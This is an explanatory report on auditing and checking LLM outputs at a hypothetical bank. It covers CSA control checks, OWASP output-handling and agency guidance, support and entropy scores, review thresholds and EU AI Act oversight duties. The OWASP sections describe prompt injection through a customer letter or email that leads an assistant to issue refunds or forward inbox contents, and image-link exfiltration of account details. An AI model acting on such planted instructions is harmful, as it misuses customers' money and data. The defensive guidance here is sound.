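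Factual errors do come up in the checks for LOG-16, which requires the organisation to log and monitor the content and metadata of all outputs. (LOG-15 does the same for inputs.) The auditor looks at whether the logs help to detect hallucinations, show the model version and the user, and let someone trace an action back to the output that triggered it. The logs should also show which outputs a reviewer rejected or changed. IAM-17 allows only authorised identities to modify an output, and its checks require the bank's software to record modified and unmodified outputs separately. The bank could calculate its override rate from those records without asking officers to keep a tally.

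The guidelines contain at least one apparent mistake. IAM-18 restricts an agent to the tools it needs, which for the complaints assistant might mean access to refunds but not to loan accounts. However, the five checks printed under it for customers concern consent preferences, anonymisation and the link between users and their activity logs, and none mentions tools. An auditor of the bank's assistant should therefore work from the wording of the control and try to make the assistant open a loan account.

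### Who owns a control

The matrix distinguishes five roles. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) defines a model provider as one that develops and trains a model. An application provider builds a product on top of a model, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) makes it responsible for the controls in what it builds. An AI customer uses the product in its own work and corresponds to the deployer. The remaining roles are the cloud service provider and the orchestrated service provider, which works between the model and the application. *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, by the audit firm Linford & Co, explains that each control belongs to one role or to several jointly. Linford & Co sees this division along the supply chain as a main difference from ISO/IEC 42001,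 which centres on a single organisation.

If the bank bought its assistant as a finished service, it is only a customer. If its own software team built the assistant on a rented model, the bank is also an application provider and has a second set of guidelines to follow. The bank can't train the model in either case, so for MDS-01, which covers the security of the training process, the Cloud Security Alliance describes a customer's main responsibility as due diligence. The bank would put security terms in the contract and ask the provider for certificates or audit reports. The bank is still responsible for supervising the letters and refunds.

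Within the bank, HRS-09 covers employees' roles, and its checks include whether policies define employees' accountability for the AI outputs they use in business decisions. A line in the staff handbook could satisfy this check even if it holds a clerk who has ninety seconds per letter accountable for the assistant's mistakes. GRC-06, which covers responsibility for governance, has a better test. The auditor picks one function, such as exception handling, and confirms from documented decisions that the person in charge is doing the job.

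### What the CSA's assurance levels add

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) runs a public registry called STAR, where companies can list assessments of their AI services. The CSA's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes two levels. At Level 1, a company assesses itself by answering a questionnaire, now 320 questions long, based on the matrix. For an additional badge, an AI-driven service called Valid-AI-ted evaluates the answers.

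Level 2 involves outside auditors, but what they check depends on the route a company takes. When the level launched on 20 November 2025, it combined an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with the questionnaire and a Valid-AI-ted score, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. Accredited auditors had therefore checked the management system, while the evidence on the matrix's controls came from the company's own answers. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Submission Guide* (2026), released in October, a company can submit a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, for the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, or for both. Another route uses SOC 2, a type of assurance report that many cloud companies already give their customers. A bank choosing a supplier should ask which route the supplier used, because a company can now reach Level 2 without an AI management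 system certificate.

### One control written out for an auditor

Under both documents, the bank has to supply the names and numbers to complete a control for the complaints assistant. The illustrative control below draws on GRC-15, IAM-17 and LOG-16, and could support A.9.2 in an ISO audit.

| Part | Large refunds proposed by the complaints assistant |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of complaints, by name, with a named deputy |
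| Trigger | A proposed refund above $1,000, or one that takes a customer's total for the month above $1,000 |
| Action | Before payment, a complaints officer compares the proposal with the account entries and the customer's own letter, then approves, changes or refuses it. The payment system holds the money until the officer decides |
| Record | The proposal, the model version, the documents the officer opened, the decision and reason, the officer's identity, and the times |
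| Test of operation | The auditor draws 25 payments that met the trigger from the payment ledger and looks for each approval |
| Test of effect | Over a quarter, internal audit slips 40 proposals with known errors into the officers' queue, and the payment system blocks them whatever the officers decide |
| Pass criterion | An authorised officer approved all 25 before payment, and officers refused or correctly changed at least 36 of the 40 |

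The auditor starts from the ledger because a payment that bypassed the officers would leave no trace in the approval log. The record of documents opened is also useful because it shows whether an officer approved a refund without opening the customer's letter, and so without making the comparison.

The test of effect is the unusual part. Internal audit would vary the errors, for example using a wrong amount, a wrong account, or a real policy that doesn't apply to the case. Officers would know that some cases are tests, but not which ones. At three minutes each, 40 cases would take two hours of officers' time per quarter.

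The pass mark of 36 is a compromise under which officers who catch 95% of errors would pass about 95% of the time and those who catch 80% would pass about 8% of the time. A smaller test would separate the two groups much less well. With ten cases and a pass mark of nine, the weaker officers would pass about 38% of the time. The result also depends on how realistic the planted errors are, since officers may catch a crude planted error and miss a subtle real one.

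### Whether certified organisations catch more errors

A management-system audit could include a test of this kind, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not require the bank to run one. The main objection to relying on certificates is that they show that a process exists, but the process may consist of officers who approve everything. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which concerns AI that controls physical machines, proposes keeping the audit result unchanged and attaching a separate diagnosis of the system. The paper applies this approach retrospectively to an incident involving a Cruise robotaxi.

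Darapaneni and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 42006, which governs the bodies that issue the certificates, itself states that a certificate gives no assurance about any particular system. They still see some value in a certificate for agents, because a certified organisation must at least have recorded in its risk assessment that the system takes actions. The bank's risk assessment would therefore show that the assistant issues refunds, so nobody could later describe it as only a drafting tool.

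iTeh's *Information technology*, a catalogue summary of ISO/IEC 42001, lists monitoring, measurement, internal audit, management review and corrective action among the standard's requirements. A certified bank therefore can't write a procedure and forget it. If customers kept complaining about wrong refunds, an auditor could ask why management had not responded. These requirements are a reasonable defence against the charge that certification is only paperwork, but they work best for errors that somebody has already noticed. The bank chooses what to measure, and if it never measures missed errors, management has no evidence of them to act on.

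According to the Cloud Security Alliance, ISO/IEC 42001 demonstrates that a management system exists, and the AI Controls Matrix demonstrates that additional controls have been implemented and assessed. An auditor using the matrix can ask for the threshold that triggers review and the log of overrides, but passing these checks does not show that reviewers catch most errors. A bank could meet every check under GRC-15 even if its officers stopped only one wrong refund in five, provided it recorded that figure and reviewed it periodically.

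Evidence from certified organisations does little to settle whether the standard helps reviewers catch more mistakes. Chaturvedi and colleagues call the evidence on adoption thin and point out that accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. *CORTEX* (2025) cites two empirical studies, by Mazzinghy and colleagues in logistics and by Ranjbar and colleagues in clinical settings, which report gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations implemented the standard. Those gains may be real, but customer trust can rise even if reviewers catch no more mistakes than before.

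Accounts from individual companies have the same limitation. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how the logistics company TVS SCS UK applied ISO/IEC 42001 to an LLM assistant by mapping the standard's requirements onto its existing management systems, particularly for information security. The company planned metrics of the assistant's effectiveness and channels for reporting quality or safety incidents, which are sensible starting points but not yet results. According to Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026), auditors raised no non-conformances when the technology group Dynascale gained its certificate. That is a good audit result, but it does not show how many outputs were wrong.

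The CSA has begun work on testing whether controls hold up against catastrophic AI risks. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) reports plans for an annex to the matrix covering these risks. The CSA plans to develop validation protocols between October and December 2026 and test the annex in pilot assessments in the first half of 2027.

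## OWASP's requirements for checking model outputs before use

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) writes voluntary guidance for the developers and testers who build checks on model outputs. OWASP is a non-profit community best known for its list of common security flaws in web applications. Much of the guidance extends to language models the old web security rule that software should check data from outside before acting on them.

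### Why software should distrust a model

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to treat the model as they would any other user and to validate whatever it passes to other software. Anyone who can influence a model's prompt can influence its output, so a program that acts on the output unchecked gives that person indirect access to its functions. A customer of the hypothetical bank can't log in to the payment system, but the complaints assistant reads the customer's letter and may turn a sentence such as "refund all fees since January" into a refund command. If the payment system accepts the command because it came from the bank's own assistant, the customer has in effect used it.

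The danger of an output depends on what it can affect. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The bank's 1,700 daily cases that end in a letter therefore need different checks from the 300 that also move money, even though one model handles both.

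OWASP is not entirely consistent about when to treat model output as untrusted. *General controls*, a chapter of its online guide the AI Exchange, says to do so if the training data or the model is untrusted. A bank that trusted its provider could conclude that the model's outputs need no checks. LLM05 is safer to follow, because a letter containing hostile instructions can mislead a model from a reputable provider, and the model can also make mistakes without interference.

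### Three risks in the Top 10

LLM05 is an entry in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the risks its contributors consider most serious. The entry mainly covers output that other software might execute, such as a system command, a database query or code that runs in a reader's browser. It does not cover a letter that is false but contains nothing executable.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers damaging actions that follow from a model's faulty or manipulated output, whatever caused the fault. OWASP attributes these actions to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. In its example, a personal assistant summarises a user's email through an extension that can also send messages, and an attacker emails instructions for the assistant to search the inbox and forward what it finds. The attack would fail if the extension could only read mail, if its login allowed only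 reading, or if the user had to press "send". OWASP also recommends logging and limiting the rate of actions, but says these only reduce the damage.

OWASP covers false statements under *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*. One of its examples is Air Canada, which a customer successfully sued after the airline's chatbot gave travellers wrong information. Restricting the chatbot's tools would not have corrected what it told them. OWASP recommends drawing answers from verified documents, checking important outputs automatically, and having people check facts where the information is critical or sensitive. It also recommends training reviewers not to rely too much on the model. This advice is sensible but much less specific than the advice in LLM05. A developer can implement "use parameterised queries" directly, but to "automatically validate key outputs" they must first decide which outputs are key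 and what to compare them with.

OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list on 3 August. It keeps all ten categories and reorders eight of them, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists excessive agency third (up from sixth), misinformation seventh (up from ninth) and improper output handling last (down from fifth).

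That fall in the ranking is a poor reason to neglect output checks. OWASP (2026) says in its September announcement that it tested its experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. This is better than relying on opinion alone, but incident records over-represent failures that somebody notices. If a customer believes an incorrect letter from the bank, the error goes unrecorded. The rise of excessive agency also makes checks on commands more important, because a malformed or manipulated command does more harm when the agent has more power.

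### Levels in the verification standard

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) consists of requirements that a tester can check, whereas it would be hard for a tester to show that a bank had failed to follow the Top 10. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, and OWASP assigns each requirement to one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI application. Level 2 is for systems that face customers, process personal data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for high-assurance settings, including regulated industries. The complaints assistant fits the descriptions of both Level 2 and Level 3, so the bank has to choose between them.

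Two pre-release draft chapters show what depends on that choice. *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security* covers agents, and *C07 モデル動作、出力制御、安全保証 (Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance)*, available in a mostly Japanese translation, covers outputs. The requirement numbers below are from the drafts, and OWASP changed at least some of them for version 1.0. For example, 9.4.3 covers tamper-evident logs in the draft but scheduled replacement of agents' credentials in version 1.0.

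| Draft requirement | Level | What a tester verifies |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1.1 | 1 | The application compares every output with a strict schema and rejects any that does not match |
| 7.1.3 | 1 | Components that process outputs treat them as untrusted input |
| 9.6.1 | 1 | Software limits which tools an agent may use and which values it may supply |
| 9.2.1 | 1 | Privileged or irreversible actions wait for a person's explicit approval |
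| 7.2.2 | 2 | The application blocks an answer, or substitutes a standard message, if its confidence score is below a set threshold |
| 9.2.2 to 9.2.5 | 2 | The approver sees the complete action; the approval covers only that action, works once and expires |
| 9.6.4 | 2 | Application code or a policy engine decides what an agent may access, never the model |
| 7.2.4 | 3 | High-risk answers undergo a further, independent check |
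| 7.3.6 | 3 | High-risk content requires a person's approval or a fresh login |
| 7.8.2 | 3 | Software traces each sourced claim to a retrieved passage and flags unsupported claims before release |

If the bank reads requirement 9.2.1 literally, a person would have to approve all 300 refunds and probably all 2,000 letters, which would take the 100 hours a day that the bank was trying to avoid. The requirement's examples of actions that need approval include financial transfers and external notifications, with no minimum amount. Tracing claims to their sources is required only at Level 3, so at Level 2 a clerk might have to approve a $5 refund while no software compared the accompanying letter with the bank's policies.

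The draft on agents refers to a fourteenth chapter for the organisation's policy on which decisions are high-risk and who may approve them. Version 1.0 has only 12 chapters, and none of their titles mentions human oversight. OWASP describes the standard as a source of technical controls and leaves governance to NIST, ISO and guides to the EU AI Act. However, *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, a summary of the standard by Beard, a security consultant, lists human approval for high-impact actions and a kill switch among the requirements for agents.

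The AI Exchange covers some of the missing policy. It advises organisations to define and document oversight tiers and prohibited autonomous actions, and to reflect them in technical policy. It also lists accountability for the model and for data among the responsibilities to assign. Under compliance, OWASP adds that every AI system should have appropriate levels of human control and oversight. The bank could use its three modes of review as the tiers, prohibit the assistant from closing accounts, and configure the payment and account systems to enforce both decisions. The Exchange doesn't set levels for these measures, so the bank would still have to decide what is appropriate.

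### A refund command on its way to the payment system

Suppose a customer disputes a $48 late fee, and the assistant produces a refund command and an email with four factual claims. The email says that the bank charged the fee on 3 March, that it is refunding $48, and that the money will arrive within five working days. It also says that the bank will waive the next two late fees under its hardship policy, but the bank has no such policy.

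Software first checks the command's structure. The payment system takes JSON, a text format for exchanging data between programs, and a schema specifies the required fields and the type of value in each. A command fails if it lacks an account number or has the word "forty-eight" where a number should be. Some suppliers can enforce the schema while the model is writing. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, offers a setting that makes a model's response conform to the developer's schema. The earlier $480 command would still pass, because its amount is a number. freeCodeCamp's tutorial *How to get reliable structured data out of an LLM* recommends separate responses to errors of syntax, structure and fact. For instance, a program can often repair a syntax error without calling the model again.

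The next check restricts values to a permitted range, as in the earlier rule that a refund must match the account and not exceed the disputed charge. It would stop the $480 command, provided the software takes the disputed charge from the bank's own records. If the assistant supplies both the refund and the disputed charge, it can enter $480 for each and pass. Even with a reliable record, the check doesn't establish whether the bank owes the customer anything. If the late fee was correct, a $48 refund would be a mistake but would still pass.

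Encoding matters when the output goes to a program that can interpret it as code. The customer may have put a fragment of web code in the complaint, and the assistant may quote it in the email. HTML encoding replaces the characters that would mark the fragment as code, so the email program displays it as text instead of running it. For databases, OWASP recommends parameterised queries, in which the developer fixes the query in advance and the model's output can only supply values. If a customer gives a database command as a surname, the database then treats it as ordinary text. The right encoding depends on the destination, so text that is safe in an email may be dangerous in a query.

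At Level 2, the draft on outputs also requires applications to stop a model's text from triggering automatic requests to an attacker's server. Image links are the usual example. A manipulated model can write the customer's account details into an image's web address, and the email program sends them to the attacker when it loads the image. Neither this safeguard nor encoding stops the invented hardship policy, because it is an ordinary English sentence.

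Permissions determine what the command can do. Following LLM06, the bank would give the assistant a function that can only refund a disputed fee and a login that reaches only the account under complaint. The payment system would check each request itself. Under draft requirement 9.6.4, model output stating that the customer is entitled to something cannot override that check.

If a refund needs an officer's approval, the draft also requires that the officer see the full amount and recipient, and that the approval apply only to those details. If the officer approves $1,200 for one account, the assistant can't use that approval for $1,900, for another account, or for a second payment of $1,200. However, none of this prevents a wrong refund that the assistant has permission to make and the officer approves.

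### Scoring factual support

By this point the $48 command has passed every check, and the email still promises to waive two fees under an invented policy. To find the false promise, software has to compare the email with something the bank accepts as true. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe a method that scores how well reference documents support an answer. In its simplest form, the score is a fraction:

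support score = supported claims ÷ all claims = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75

At a threshold of 0.85, which Chaturvedi and colleagues use in their example, the email goes to a person. The bank should hold the refund too, because the money would be hard to recover if an officer later found that the fee was correct.

Software has to split the email into claims and check whether a passage in the account records or policies supports each one. It might measure textual similarity, or use a second model to assess whether one statement follows from another. Either method can be wrong. For example, "the bank may waive late fees" is very similar to "the bank will waive late fees" but doesn't support it.

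The threshold is also more lenient for longer letters. One unsupported claim out of four brings the score below 0.85, but one out of seven gives 6 ÷ 7, or about 0.86, and the letter is sent. An invented policy could therefore pass the check if the letter also contains enough supported facts about dates and amounts. Draft requirement 7.8.2 avoids this by flagging any sourced claim that lacks support, and the bank could apply that rule at least to claims about money and policies.

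Another requirement in the draft on outputs, at Level 2, takes fewer resources. The software records which tools the assistant used and flags confident factual statements made without a relevant lookup first. For example, if the email cites a hardship policy but the assistant never opened the policy database, the citation is suspicious however it is worded.

A letter can get a perfect support score and still be wrong. If the bank withdrew a policy last month but left it in the database, a letter that cites it scores 1.0. So does a letter that accurately describes a real policy for which the customer doesn't qualify, unless the software treats eligibility as a claim to check. The score also doesn't measure omissions, such as a missing paragraph about the right to go to the ombudsman.

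### Measuring disagreement between answers

If the bank has no suitable reference documents, it can ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ. The measure is entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they spread over more groups. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy H is

H = −Σ p ln p

where Σ means adding up over the groups and ln is the natural logarithm. In the earlier example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, with ten answers in groups of 7, 2 and 1, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

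H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The unit is the nat, which goes with the natural logarithm. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

Chaturvedi and colleagues also give a normalised value of about 0.73, which is 0.80 divided by ln 3, the highest entropy possible with three groups. The bank should be careful with the normalised value, because two groups of five answers score 1.0 and so do ten answers that all differ, even though the ten answers are much more varied.

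This test works even if the bank can reach the model only through a provider's interface. Its weakness is that the formula accounts for the sizes of the groups but not for which group is right. If all ten answers cite the same invented policy, there is one group with a share of 1. Since ln 1 is 0, the entropy is 0, the same as if all ten were correct.

Consistent errors are likely when the cause is the same in every run. The model may have learned a false association in training, or the prompt may include an obsolete document each time. Repeated sampling can miss these errors because it reveals those that vary with the random choice of words. A support check can still catch an invented policy that appears in every sample, because the policy is missing from the bank's list. If the list is out of date, the letter can pass both tests.

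### When a review is worth its cost

Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that no threshold suits every deployment. They say an organisation should set its own using examples with known answers, weighing the consequences of false alarms against those of missed errors. They treat this as a decision about accountability as well as a technical one, and want the organisation to record its reason. The bank could justify its threshold with a simple calculation.

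Suppose a review costs $5 and always catches the error, and an error that nobody catches costs the bank $200. Let p now stand for the chance that a letter contains an error. Without a review, the expected cost is $200 × p. With one, it is $5 whether or not there is an error. Review pays when

200p > 5, or p > 0.025

so the bank should refer any letter with more than a 2.5% chance of error. The loss makes a large difference. If a wrong refund would cost $1,200, the break-even chance falls to about 0.4%, which is a reason to review large refunds even when the assistant rarely gets them wrong.

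The assumption that reviewers catch every error is generous. If they catch only a share r of the errors, the rule becomes p > 5 ÷ (200r). The break-even point is about 3.1% for reviewers who catch 80% of errors, and 12.5% for the officers in the earlier example who found one wrong refund in five. The rule therefore implies that a bank with inattentive reviewers should refer fewer letters to them, but the bank would usually do better to find out why they miss so much.

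The rule also requires an actual probability of error, and a support score of 0.75 does not mean a 25% chance of error. As with confidence scores, the bank would have to compare support scores with outcomes on settled complaints. The hypothetical results below are for 1,000 letters.

| Support score | Letters | Letters with errors | Error rate | Cost of reviewing all | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
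| 0.95 or more | 800 | 8 | 1% | $4,000 | $1,600 |
| 0.85 to just under 0.95 | 150 | 9 | 6% | $750 | $1,800 |
| Below 0.85 | 50 | 15 | 30% | $250 | $3,000 |

On these figures, the threshold of 0.85 is too low. The middle group is worth reviewing, so the bank should refer every letter that scores below 0.95. The bank would need to redo the table after changing the model or the prompt, since either change could alter the error rate at a given score. The table also uses one average loss, but a letter that wrongly tells a bereaved customer to repay a debt may cost far more than $200. The bank could refer any letter that asks a bereaved customer to repay a debt, regardless of its score.

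### Which outputs reach a reviewer

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how easily a referral rule can go wrong. Yorke had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions put to UK prime ministers between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics, and compared the results with labels already assigned by human coders. The experiment used eight reasonable set-ups of the model. One was the default, and each of the others changed one feature, for example by removing the worked examples from the prompt or having the model reason step by step before answering.

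The set-ups were about equally accurate, matching the human label on 68.2% to 70.3% of questions, but they disagreed with one another on 291 of the 1,199 questions with complete results (24.3%). They all gave the same label on the other 908, and that label differed from the human one on 191 of them (21%). A bank that skipped review whenever the set-ups agreed would have released all 191.

Some of the 191 disagreements with the human coders may not be errors. Yorke describes a question about a women's refuge in financial crisis, which the coders filed under law and crime and three set-ups filed under social welfare. Both labels are defensible. The number of disagreements is therefore an imperfect count of mistakes, though at least some of them probably are mistakes.

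Yorke then applied the same hypothetical review rule to every set-up, referring any label with a score below 0.99. The score was the highest probability the model gave to any valid topic code at a chosen point in its output. The rule referred between 0.9% and 41.0% of labels, depending on the set-up.

| Set-up | Referred for review | Accuracy of all labels | Accuracy of labels not referred |
|---|---|---|---|
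| Default | 36.0% | 69.6% | 83.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.9% | 68.5% | 68.7% |

An organisation could truthfully say that a person reviews every uncertain output whether it used the default or step-by-step reasoning. Under the default, the reviewer would have received 432 labels, including roughly 240 of the 365 that differed from the human coding. With step-by-step reasoning, the reviewer would have received about 11 labels, and about 370 discrepancies would have gone through unreviewed.

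Of the labels that the default left unreviewed, 16.4% differed from the human labels, so a score of at least 0.99 did not mean a 1% chance of error. At the bank's hypothetical costs, which put the break-even point at 2.5%, reviewing every label would have been worthwhile.

The most serious limitation is how Yorke extracted the score. When a model reasons before it answers, the score may be taken from a point before the final answer, which makes it a poor measure of the model's confidence in its label. The result is therefore weak evidence that reasoning makes models overconfident. It is better evidence about referral rules, because a deployer could make the same mistake when adding reasoning to a prompt, and the 0.99 in the written rule would not change.

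The experiment covers one task and one model, and Yorke kept usable labels and scores for only eight of the original 17 set-ups. It included no reviewers, so it shows which labels would have reached a person but not how many that person would have corrected. Other tasks might produce a much smaller range.

Yorke also examined 37 UK and EU policy documents, some of which advise public bodies to send uncertain outputs to trained reviewers. The documents leave organisations to decide how to extract the score that triggers a review. The bank would therefore need to test the whole referral procedure, and repeat the test whenever the prompt or model changes. A sudden fall in referrals from 300 letters a day to 10 should prompt an investigation. Clerks would also need to read a random sample of the letters that the rule releases, to find errors with high scores.

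## The EU AI Act's duties of human oversight

OWASP's advice on sending letters to a clerk is voluntary, but the EU AI Act is law. Breaches of most of the Act's duties on high-risk systems can bring a company a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act classes systems as high-risk if they could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and the duty of human oversight in Article 14 covers only these systems. If the hypothetical bank has customers in the EU, it first has to work out whether its assistant is high-risk.

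### Why the complaints assistant is probably outside the rules

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first covers AI in regulated products that need a third-party safety assessment, and the second covers systems whose intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes that the list includes evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or establishing their credit score, with an exception for fraud detection. According to *Recital 58*, part of the Act's preamble, these credit systems are high-risk because they determine people's access to money and essential services.

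The European Commission's *Essential Services* page illustrates the boundary with examples, some of which closely resemble uses of a language model.

| What the system does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Handles complaints after a loan decision | No | It does not evaluate creditworthiness |
| Helps an applicant complete a credit form | No | It takes no part in the assessment |
| Produces a credit score to support a loan decision | Yes | The score is a measure of creditworthiness |
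| Answers a caseworker's legal questions about one person's claim to care benefits | Yes | The answers materially influence the decision |
| Summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits | Listed, but exempt | The task is narrow, and the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports |

The bank's assistant handles disputed fees, which are further from lending than complaints about refused loans. It is therefore probably not high-risk, even though it pays out money without approval. This classification is uncertain because the guidelines are a draft, even the final version won't be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

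In the last row of the table, human review helps exempt a system from the high-risk category. If the caseworker reads only the summary, the reason for the exemption disappears, but outsiders see no sign of this. Organisations therefore have an incentive to write a review step into their procedures whether or not anyone follows it. Lenders have less room to do so because the exemption, in Article 6(3), does not cover systems that profile individuals.

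A small change to the assistant could make the bank subject to the rules. Suppose it starts reading the salary and payment history of customers who complain about overdraft fees, and recommends whether to offer them a larger overdraft. It would then be evaluating creditworthiness, and according to the law firm William Fry, a system that does so is high-risk whatever else it does. The bank would do better to keep the credit evaluation in a separate system.

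The change could also alter the bank's legal role. Under Article 25, a deployer that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose may take on the provider's obligations, and the draft guidelines apply this to general-purpose systems too. A provider cannot avoid these obligations merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. If its sales material presents the product as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of the product's intended purpose.

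### When the duties begin

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) postponed the human oversight duties. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) records that the European Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and that it entered into force on 27 July. The duties for uses in Annex III, including credit assessment, now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI in regulated products, such as lifts, they begin on 2 August 2028, a year later.

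The Act's general application date remained 2 August 2026, which may be why some 2026 papers, such as the *LAAF* review, wrongly apply that date to the high-risk duties. The *Article 26* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates for deployers.

According to Modulos, which sells AI governance software, the duties do not apply to systems already on the market before the new dates until their design changes significantly, although systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank that launches a credit assistant in early 2027 might therefore still be exempt in 2028. The bank would be unwise to rely on this for long, since replacing the underlying language model could well count as a significant change.

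Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and gave Brussels more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but critics who think it demands too little could also argue that the omnibus changed little of substance on oversight, since the Commission's consolidated text marks no amendment in Article 14.

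### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 mainly binds the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or both. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as of July 2026, requires the system to reach the deployer in a form that enables its overseers to do five things. For example, the bank might buy a separate credit assistant that reads an applicant's accounts and recommends a decision to a loan officer.

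The officer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. An average error rate is not much help with this. If the assistant's error rate is 2% for salaried applicants and 9% for self-employed ones, and 15% of applicants are self-employed, its overall error rate is about 3%. The officer needs to know both rates to have a reason to spend longer on self-employed applicants.

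The system must also enable officers to remain aware of automation bias, which researchers have also measured among clinicians. This is the weakest of the five abilities, because a person can be aware of a bias and still act on it. A provider might try to satisfy the wording with a banner that warns officers not to rely on the recommendation, but officers would probably stop noticing it within a week. Hiding the recommendation until the officer has recorded a provisional view would be better, though the Act doesn't specify this.

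Officers must be able to interpret the output correctly. If the assistant displays "0.8", they need to know whether this is the chance that the applicant will repay, the model's confidence in its recommendation, or a ranking against other applicants. Asking the model to explain its output is risky because it can make up its reasons. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that overseers need a system transparent enough to give them something substantive to review. It also warns that software for explaining models can make a biased model appear unbiased.

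In any particular situation, the officer must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A screen with only an "approve" button would not meet this requirement. It is harder to judge a screen where the officer can approve in one click but needs a written justification and a manager's consent to override, because the officer can disagree but each disagreement might take ten minutes longer. Reversal also requires more than pressing a button if the bank has already sent the refusal or paid out the loan.

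Finally, the officer must be able to intervene or stop the system, and the system must halt in a safe state. For the credit assistant, a safe state might mean that all pending applications move to a human queue. The stop would be inadequate if the bank's software kept sending refusals that the model had recommended before it was stopped.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output. The provider has to enable the five abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context, so human-on-the-loop monitoring may be enough for some systems. A bank, for example, could approve a large loan with one officer's consent, or perhaps none, without breaching the article. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before the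 deployer acts on it, unless the system is used for policing, migration, border control or asylum and EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

### What the bank has to do for its reviewers

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". A provider's well-designed override button may not help much if the bank using the system gives the job to a temporary clerk with a target of forty cases an hour. The Act doesn't mention time, but it is hard to see how ninety seconds per case could count as adequate support for someone who has to read six months of bank statements.

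The bank must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. If the bank has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use. A bank that complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial law is treated as meeting the monitoring duty, but it must still assign competent reviewers.

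Lenders that assess individuals' creditworthiness also have to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before deployment, which under Article 27 must describe how they will implement human oversight. The Commission has drafted a template for the assessment, and Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that feedback is open until 15 January 2027. Lenders will have to notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, of the results. This is a better start towards accountability in Bovens's sense than NIST's documents provide, because an outside body with enforcement powers receives the lender's account of its own arrangements.

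### Logs and explanations

An officer's decision can be challenged later only if someone has recorded it. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring operation. For remote biometric identification, the log must also identify the people who verified a match. The Act sets no such minimum for credit systems, so a provider could argue that it only has to log inputs, outputs and errors.

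*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that such logs are not enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and the way people exercise oversight. This is debatable as a reading of Article 12, since the text leaves open whether an override is a relevant event, but it is sound practical advice. The bank's control for large refunds already records which documents the officer opened, and the credit assistant's log should too.

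Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep them as part of the documentation that financial law requires. Six months would be too short for many loan disputes. If an applicant complains to an ombudsman after eight months and the bank has deleted its logs, the bank may be unable to reconstruct what the loan officer saw.

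Article 86 gives applicants a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. An applicant could therefore ask why the bank refused the loan and whether the officer followed the assistant's recommendation. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must be good enough for people to challenge the decision.

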